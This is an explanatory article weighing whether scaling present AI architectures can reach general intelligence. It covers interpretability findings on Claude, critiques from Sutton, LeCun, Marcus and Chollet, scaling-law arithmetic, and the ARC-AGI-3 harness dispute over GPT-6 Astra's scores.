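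Recurrent-depth models are large versions of the looped transformers that theorists have studied. Jonas Geiping and his colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. Users can choose how many times it repeats its loop before producing each token. More repetitions improved its results, especially in mathematics. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results inside this model while it did arithmetic and found only limited signs of them. Extra repetitions brought small gains in those tests, and the model remained well behind models that write out their steps. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for people to inspect.

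### The words inside Claude

Ordinary LLMs do some unwritten reasoning too, and much of it seems to use representations of human words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make Anthropic's Claude models likely to say particular words, either immediately or later. Their method calculates how a small change at one layer affects the network's final numbers:

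J = average of ∂(final numbers) / ∂(numbers at this layer)

For example, increasing one internal number might change the later score for "France" at a rate of 3 in one text, 1 in another and −1 in a third. The average is 1, so increasing the number generally pushes the model towards outputting "France". The real calculation averages over 1,000 texts and covers every token in the model's vocabulary. It can then list the words that a layer most tends to make the model output.

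When the researchers told Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the method found "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" inside the network, although "halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and many parts of the network can use them. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can recall France's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts with these patterns suppressed, but it could not do more complex reasoning.

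Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can access. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) says that some of the later findings were partly responses to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful but far from a full replication.

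The active words are more like a short list than a sentence, since the method measures each word's strength but finds no grammar connecting them. The "language of thought" that some cognitive scientists attribute to people is different. Liu and colleagues describe it as resembling a general-purpose programming language, with variables and repeated steps. An LLM that writes and runs Python comes closer to that idea, but the code runs outside the network.

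The method also favours words because it starts from the model's vocabulary. In its basic form, it can't find a concept that takes more than one token or one that has no name. Most of the model's internal patterns lie outside the workspace, and they may include the kind of unnamed distinctions that Wolfram described. But many of the patterns that Claude depends on most for complex reasoning correspond to ordinary words, so there is little sign that it had to invent a new language for such reasoning.

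## Why do some researchers think present AI cannot become general?

The best-known critics of LLMs object to how the models are designed and how they learn. They mostly have no objection to Python, two-valued circuits or digital chips. In February 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that making LLMs larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Almost a year later, Fortune (2026) reported that there was still a clear split at the World Economic Forum in Davos over how close present models were to human intelligence.

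Critics mainly object that LLMs stop learning when training ends, need far more data than people do, learn from text rather than from the effects of their own actions, and fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. The critics propose different remedies, some of which conflict.

### Models that stop learning

An LLM can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, because the correction is still in its context window. The next conversation starts with the same weights as before. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zeros for long-term memory.

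Richard Sutton thinks LLMs have a basic flaw. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they don't adjust when events surprise them. He also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance.

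In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method, temporal difference learning, that learns from changes in its own predictions:

corrected estimate = old estimate + α × (new estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 30 minutes, hits a traffic jam after 5, and now expects to need 35 more, for a total of 40. With α = 0.1, the system raises its estimate for such trips from 30 to 31 before the driver arrives, and nobody has to supply the right answer. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the brain's dopamine system uses the same method.

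Leaving training switched on causes trouble because new lessons can overwrite old ones. The toy network had weights of 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3, and its target was 2 for the inputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. Training on this example alone eventually changes the two middle weights to 2.3 and −0.3, which gives exactly 2. If a second example then has inputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 and a target of 3, the network's output is 2.3 + 3 = 5.3, so training lowers both of the weights involved by 1.15. The second example now comes out right, but the first gives 1.15 − 0.3 = 0.85, which is further from its target than the 1.2 it gave before any training. Middle weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a last weight of 1.5 would get both right, and training on the two examples together would find such a solution. Developers therefore mix old and new material, but a system that learned all its life would have more and more old material to revisit.

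Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta trained an image-recognition network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% at the end, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline.

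LLMs can already update their own weights to some extent. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a 7-billion-weight model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. They rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers later. It then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without access to the text, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passages alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

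Many developers would rather leave the weights alone and have the agent keep notes in files. An agent that takes in 50,000 tokens a day would fill a 256,000-token window in about five days, and after that it would depend on its summaries and on finding the right file. Such notes may be enough for remembering a customer's preferences, but they seem less suitable for a skill, which people improve by practice and often can't put into words. A separate set of 550 billion weights for each user would take up 275 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, though small add-ons to shared weights would need much less.

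Sutton's remedy is a different way of learning. It calls for neither a new logic nor a new kind of computer.

### Learning from less

Transformer's example of human efficiency is a Florida teenager, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to be eligible for a licence, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because 200 million miles is the distance Waymo's cars have driven, not the minimum they needed to learn. The teenager also has sixteen years of experience of moving objects before the first lesson.

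The gap in language is about as wide. A 13-year-old has heard something like 100 million words. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times as many. Olmo Hybrid roughly halved the tokens needed, and closing the gap would take about 17 such halvings.

Whether people learn from less data than AI does depends on what counts as data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than twenty trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each. LeCun uses the comparison to argue that text contains too little information about the world. It also undermines the claim that children learn from very little data. However, much of what children see is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and reason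 without any visual data.

Evolution may have given people a head start in learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes. That is far too small to hold a trained LLM, but it could hold useful biases about what to learn. For example, newborn babies prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career, and says models resemble the first. Sutskever believes some principle of learning is missing but hasn't published what he thinks it is.

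After their expensive training, LLMs sometimes need very few examples to learn something new. In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the model learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam found in 2025 that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences. The models made little use of its explanations of grammar, which a human student would find helpful.

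### Predicting words and predicting consequences

AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video. A passive agent typically learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what.

The program about rain and sprinklers shows the difference. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.71, but wetting the grass with a hose leaves it at 0.2. Data from untouched lawns would support the 0.71 figure, but using that figure to predict the effect of the hose would be a mistake.

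However, text contains many reports of experiments, repairs and accidents, including what people did and what happened next. An LLM that runs a program, gets an error message and changes the code is also acting and observing the result. AAAI itself says that a physical body is sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary.

Studies of whether networks learn underlying rules from prediction have had mixed results. In 2022 researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its internal numbers encoded the positions of the pieces, and changing those numbers changed the moves it predicted. In 2025 researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it predicted the next positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets,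 its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had predicted the orbits using shortcuts rather than anything like Newton's law.

LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), leaves out detail that nobody could predict. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so a certain pixel will be either black (0) or white (1). A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 0.5, a grey that never occurs. LLMs avoid this problem by giving every possible token a probability, but doing the same for every possible video is much harder.

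Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video in this way:

1. An encoder turns the visible parts of a video clip into embeddings, while other parts stay hidden.
2. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces embeddings for the whole clip, including the hidden parts.
3. A predictor uses the embeddings of the visible parts to predict those of the hidden parts.
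4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the prediction and the copy's embeddings.

If the encoder gave every clip the embedding (0, 0), the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's researchers prevented this by keeping the training step from adjusting the encoder's copy directly. Instead, the copy slowly follows changes in the encoder.

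They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. The predictor learned to predict the next embedding from the current one and a proposed movement. To give the robot a task, the researchers showed it a photograph of the result they wanted. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the goal's embedding was (3, 1). If the system predicts one movement will lead to (2, 0) and another to (2, 1), the differences from the goal add up to 2 and 1, so it chooses the second. The robot makes that movement, and the system repeats the process with a new image.

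The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that imitates human demonstrations, managed 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, compared with about four minutes for a model that predicted complete video images. These results support LeCun's claim that predicting embeddings is an efficient way to plan. But the robot needed photographs of the intermediate stages, so it didn't work out the whole plan itself, and moving cups is much simpler than planning a business or a proof.

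LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which aims to build models that predict the effects of actions in many fields, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. The publication Transformer says that simulating actions in advance is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. In March 2026 LeCun and several university researchers published LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million weights that can be trained on a single GPU in a few hours. It plans quickly and has a simpler way to prevent the encoder from giving every input the same representation, but it was tested on simulated control tasks. There is therefore still little evidence that JEPA could lead to general intelligence.

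LeCun wants a new architecture and a new training goal, but his architecture still uses existing components. The encoder in V-JEPA 2, for example, is a transformer.

### Unfamiliar combinations

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s for failing on cases unlike those in their training data. In one of his early examples, a network learns to repeat four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

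The mistake arises because training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The last input digit is always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never change. The target for the last output is also always 0, so the network learns to output 0 there whatever the input. A programmer could write "output = input", which would hold for every number.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so practice in copying one digit also helps it copy the others. Changing the architecture therefore largely solved this problem without adding symbols. Marcus says the same kind of failure keeps coming back in larger systems. According to R&D World, his examples in an October 2025 Royal Society lecture included models that can't label the parts of an elephant.

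*The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025, provides stronger evidence. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small towers and failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle.

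Critics replied that writing out thousands of moves tests the ability to produce long answers as much as reasoning, and that a model can write a few lines of code that solve a tower of any height. They also found that some versions of the study's river-crossing puzzle had no solution. The Apple study is old for this field, but the main weakness it found hasn't disappeared. In the tests of state tracking, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 still failed on long sequences of simple swaps.

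Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that present models are "very jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some easy ones. According to R&D World, he expects AGI within a couple of years, and he expects it to still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. He and Marcus disagree partly about what the models will be able to do and partly about whether a system with such gaps should be called general.

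Marcus wants hybrid systems with specialised parts, including symbolic ones, because he thinks the mind also has parts that work in different ways. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of biological molecules. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, publicly praised Marcus for his criticism of LLMs, and R&D World treats that as a reversal. But Sutton objects to LLMs because they depend on human writing instead of experience, so he wants less human knowledge in the system, whereas Marcus wants more built-in structure.

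François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a model trained on thousands of similar problems can have a lot of skill but little intelligence. His tests therefore use puzzles that people can work out from a few examples.

Chollet proposes a new architecture in which the computer searches for a short, explicit program that fits the examples, and a neural network suggests where to look. If there are 30 possible operations and the program needs five, there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million, programs to check. If the network narrows each choice to the three most promising operations, 3⁵, or 243, remain. But the network still has to make good suggestions on unfamiliar problems, which is the ability in dispute. Meanwhile, LLM agents have become much better at Chollet's own tests, as Rodionov's scores of over 90%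 on public ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate.

### Do these critics blame binary computing?

All of these proposals can run on binary computers. V-JEPA 2 runs on GPUs, AlphaFold 3 is ordinary digital software, and digital computers have done the kind of program search Chollet proposes for decades. Sutskever says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", which implies that he expects to try different ideas on the same machines. Marcus and Chollet want more explicit symbols and rules, but existing logics and programming languages can express those.

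Bui (2025) makes a much more sweeping criticism in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, arguing that present neural networks can't produce AGI at any scale. He says this is because they lack the right structure and can't reorganise themselves, and he explicitly rules out insufficient computing power as the cause. His argument is conceptual and has much less experimental support than the work on forgetting or on the Tower of Hanoi. Kirkpatrick is unusual among the critics of present AI in calling for a new kind of computer.

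### Researchers who left the large laboratories

Several critics have left large companies to pursue other designs. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has no products and says little about its methods. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and thinks more scale alone will no longer transform what AI can do.

Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, argued that present models have no good way to update their knowledge after a failure. He left OpenAI in January 2026, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. According to press reports, his start-up, Core Automation, is planning models that learn continually from experience and need far less data, and is also looking for an alternative to the transformer.

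David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning. Chollet left Google in 2024 and co-founded Ndea to work on program search.

These departures are stronger evidence that researchers disagree than that either side is right. The founders have to convince investors that the large laboratories are missing something, and the heads of those laboratories have to convince their own investors of the opposite. Tworek and Sutskever know from working in these laboratories what scaling can achieve, but so do the many colleagues who stayed.

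### What Altman said about a new architecture

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting in March 2026 that there was another architecture to find. Marcus presented this as an admission that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI.

Altman made the remark on 14 February at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford University. Asked which part of AI was as underrated now as OpenAI had been in 2016, he said he would look for a new architecture, and that models were finally smart enough to help find one. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes him as expecting a gain as big "as transformers were over LSTMs". An LSTM is an older network that reads text in order and carries a memory from one word to the next.

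Altman predicted that AI would help to find this better architecture, but he didn't say that AGI would require it. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in the same talk he told second-year students they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". His prediction about the architecture is compatible with reaching AGI by scaling first.

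Altman was more direct in a later talk at Stanford, where he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He also conceded that LLMs seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. Marcus is right that this falls short of Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but the TreeHacks remark doesn't support the headline Marcus gave it.

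### What the AAAI survey measured

The figure critics cite most often comes from the survey that accompanied the March 2025 AAAI report. In that survey, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone wouldn't be enough.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Companies that build the largest models therefore had a small share of the votes. Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about scaling, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

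Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as being about LLMs, but the survey question was about scaling up all current approaches. A researcher who expected transformers to become general after one improvement in training could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who thought the whole approach was hopeless. So the 76% can't be counted as support for any particular remedy, let alone for a new logic or a new kind of computer.

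The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much larger survey, but its 4,260 responses date from June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues mainly studied the risks and benefits of AI, and they cite AAAI's 76% for opinion on scaling. They are also sceptical of asking AI researchers to forecast the technology at all, since earlier work in sociology suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

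## What supports the view that scaling present architectures is enough?

People who expect a large enough transformer to become generally intelligent rely mainly on the record so far, in which more computing power has repeatedly achieved what critics thought would take a new idea. No theorem shows that they are right. Even in an article about researchers who are betting against scaling, the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

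### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) based the conclusion of *The Bitter Lesson* on the history of several fields. Chess researchers spent years building their understanding of the game into programs, but the computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later did better still, using even less human knowledge and more computation.

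Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling, while researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same computing power. If computing power were fixed, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that can't. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

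This history is good evidence against projects such as Cyc. It is weaker evidence that transformers will lead to AGI, because Sutton's examples all involved well-defined tasks, and general intelligence doesn't. The essay doesn't discuss LLMs, and his argument can count against them because they learn from human writing, while Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that LLMs could become another example of the lesson if systems that learn from experience overtake them.

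### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's loss falls as developers add weights and training data. An LLM's loss is calculated from the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next, rather than from squared error as in the toy network. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If "chocolate" gets 0.2, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and if it gets 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The model's loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a test text.

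In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives:

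1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, it gives:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The computation for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. The gap between the loss and its floor falls from 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase in computation would reduce it to 0.06. Scaling keeps helping, but each halving of the gap takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one before.

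The exact numbers are less secure than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues reconstructed much of the data from the DeepMind paper's graphs and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their version is:

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. The original formula's forecast of 1.81 is slightly below the lowest loss the corrected formula allows, so no model could reach it if the correction is right. Both formulas predict smooth improvement with no sudden stop, which matters most to advocates of scaling.

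Data could also become a limit. According to the formula, if D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85, which is worse than the model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. NVIDIA has already trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, so the estimate leaves room for roughly one more tenfold increase. Developers can also reuse the same text several times, buy private text, or have models write new text, but none of these is a perfect substitute for new human writing.

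### Does lower loss mean more ability?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code that it had kept out of their training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training one very large predictor, and that other methods mainly harness its intelligence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he associates with each level. The percentages in this table follow from the losses:

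| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful chains of thought |
| a later model | 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | not yet known |

These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's, because the test text is different and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

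A small change in average loss can hide a large change in ability. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on difficult reasoning, and a better model raises its probability for these tokens from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.01 × ln 50, or about 0.04. But the loss could fall by the same amount if a model got slightly better at guessing where programmers put their brackets. Scaling laws predict the average loss, but they don't predict which abilities will come with it. Pachocki himself says that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

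Loss and capability are only loosely connected in OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from further training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan helped write the first well-known scaling law for LLMs in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it measures a model before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve science problems or write code.

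OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) thinks the explanation is more ordinary, arguing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

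If gw is right, the bend supports scaling, because the loss started to fall quickly when OpenAI began building larger models again. If new research ideas caused most of the improvement, the bend is evidence for better methods instead. The published graph can't distinguish between these explanations because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the amount of computation. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape may come from how OpenAI made the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

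A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model either. GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, but in *AI #197* Mowshowitz found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one person's judgement, which the loss on held-out code couldn't have predicted.

### What is a "present architecture"?

Scaling once meant building a larger version of the 2017 transformer. Today's leading systems differ from that design in several ways, so whether scaling is enough depends on how many of those changes count as scaling.

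Many present models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. With 64 experts and four picks, the model uses one sixteenth of the experts' weights for each token. Developers can therefore add many weights without adding much arithmetic, and a single parameter count N no longer describes the model. Other models, called hybrids, replace some attention layers with state-space layers or similar ones, as Olmo Hybrid does. Nemotron 3 Ultra is both a hybrid and a mixture of experts.

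Reinforcement learning now also lets developers use more computation in training without more human text, provided that something can check the results. In mathematics, for example, the model might attempt the same problem sixteen times. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

Letting a model think longer uses more computation after training. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 22 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Rodionov notes that repeated attempts help only if someone or something can pick out the correct one. They also don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

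Finally, the harness gives the model tools and memory. Raschka says the first stage of training supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that more weights and more text are enough. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, and most of the later model's improvements came from something other than more weights and text. The claim could instead be defined broadly, so that scaling includes anything that uses a neural network and a lot of computation, but then it would be almost impossible to refute. Even success by LeCun would confirm it, because the encoder in his V-JEPA 2 is a transformer.

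Scott Alexander takes a similarly broad view in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that new methods have tended to appear when an old one could no longer turn computation into results, and that they let scaling continue. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the laboratories to try the alternatives they already have until one works. This may be a reasonable way to forecast progress, but it doesn't support the claim that present architectures are enough.

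A more useful version of this view allows transformers and their close relatives, next-token prediction, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and a harness with tools and notes. It excludes JEPA, the kind of program search Chollet proposes, and models that keep changing their weights as they work. This version could turn out to be false, and most of the recent evidence bears on it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress began to improve faster around the time when developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the acceleration was mostly at OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025, possibly because the same change reached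 them later. So the acceleration seems to have come from a new way to use computation, not from larger base models.

The improvement was uneven, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on working under such restrictions. If this is the reason, the new training mostly improves the skills developers train for, which is less than advocates of scaling need.

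### Puzzle games that were meant to be hard for AI

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 games, which Rodionov used in his experiments, come with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a different harness.

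ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it scores efficiency against their median number of actions on each level. Rodionov uses a similar score for a set of mazes. An agent that takes twice the reference number of actions gets (1/2)², or a quarter, of the marks. Under such a rule, an agent that tries every button thousands of times scores almost nothing.

ARC Prize had expected this to keep people ahead of AI. But in the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

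Astra also wrote notes in a shorthand of its own, such as this plan for moving some coloured mechanisms:

extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

In another setup, the model could run code and built small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus and Chollet want explicit symbols and rules in AI systems, and here a model produced both when they were useful. ARC Prize describes the notes as shorthand rather than a full programming language. They still weaken the argument that developers must build a symbolic part into the architecture, though the rules a model writes for itself may be wrong.

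It is less clear how much this supports scaling, because OpenAI hasn't published how Astra differs from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from new ideas. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on a broader test, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which was the same score as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra shared first place on a later version. But a model can evidently improve enormously on unfamiliar puzzle games without much improvement in its average score across many other tasks.

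### Which harness should count?

The dispute began with low scores that OpenAI found hard to believe. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on two-dimensional puzzle games, though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again before each move, sometimes without the record of the moves from which it had learned the rules.

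OpenAI changed one setting to keep the private reasoning and another to summarize the oldest material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the records of human players that the average person would score 48%.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September. Its Standard harness lets every model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. The results at each level of reasoning effort were:

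| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning helped Astra little when it had good memory. When its memory was poor, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 percentage points and cut the cost of the run from $48,090 to $26,098.

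OpenAI argues that the settings should match how people use its models. ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal interface makes comparisons fair, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Both arguments are sensible because they concern different questions. Comparing two models requires using the same harness, so the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. The 99.9% is the better measure of what a complete system can do, and it counts if "present architectures" includes harnesses, as it does on the more useful reading.

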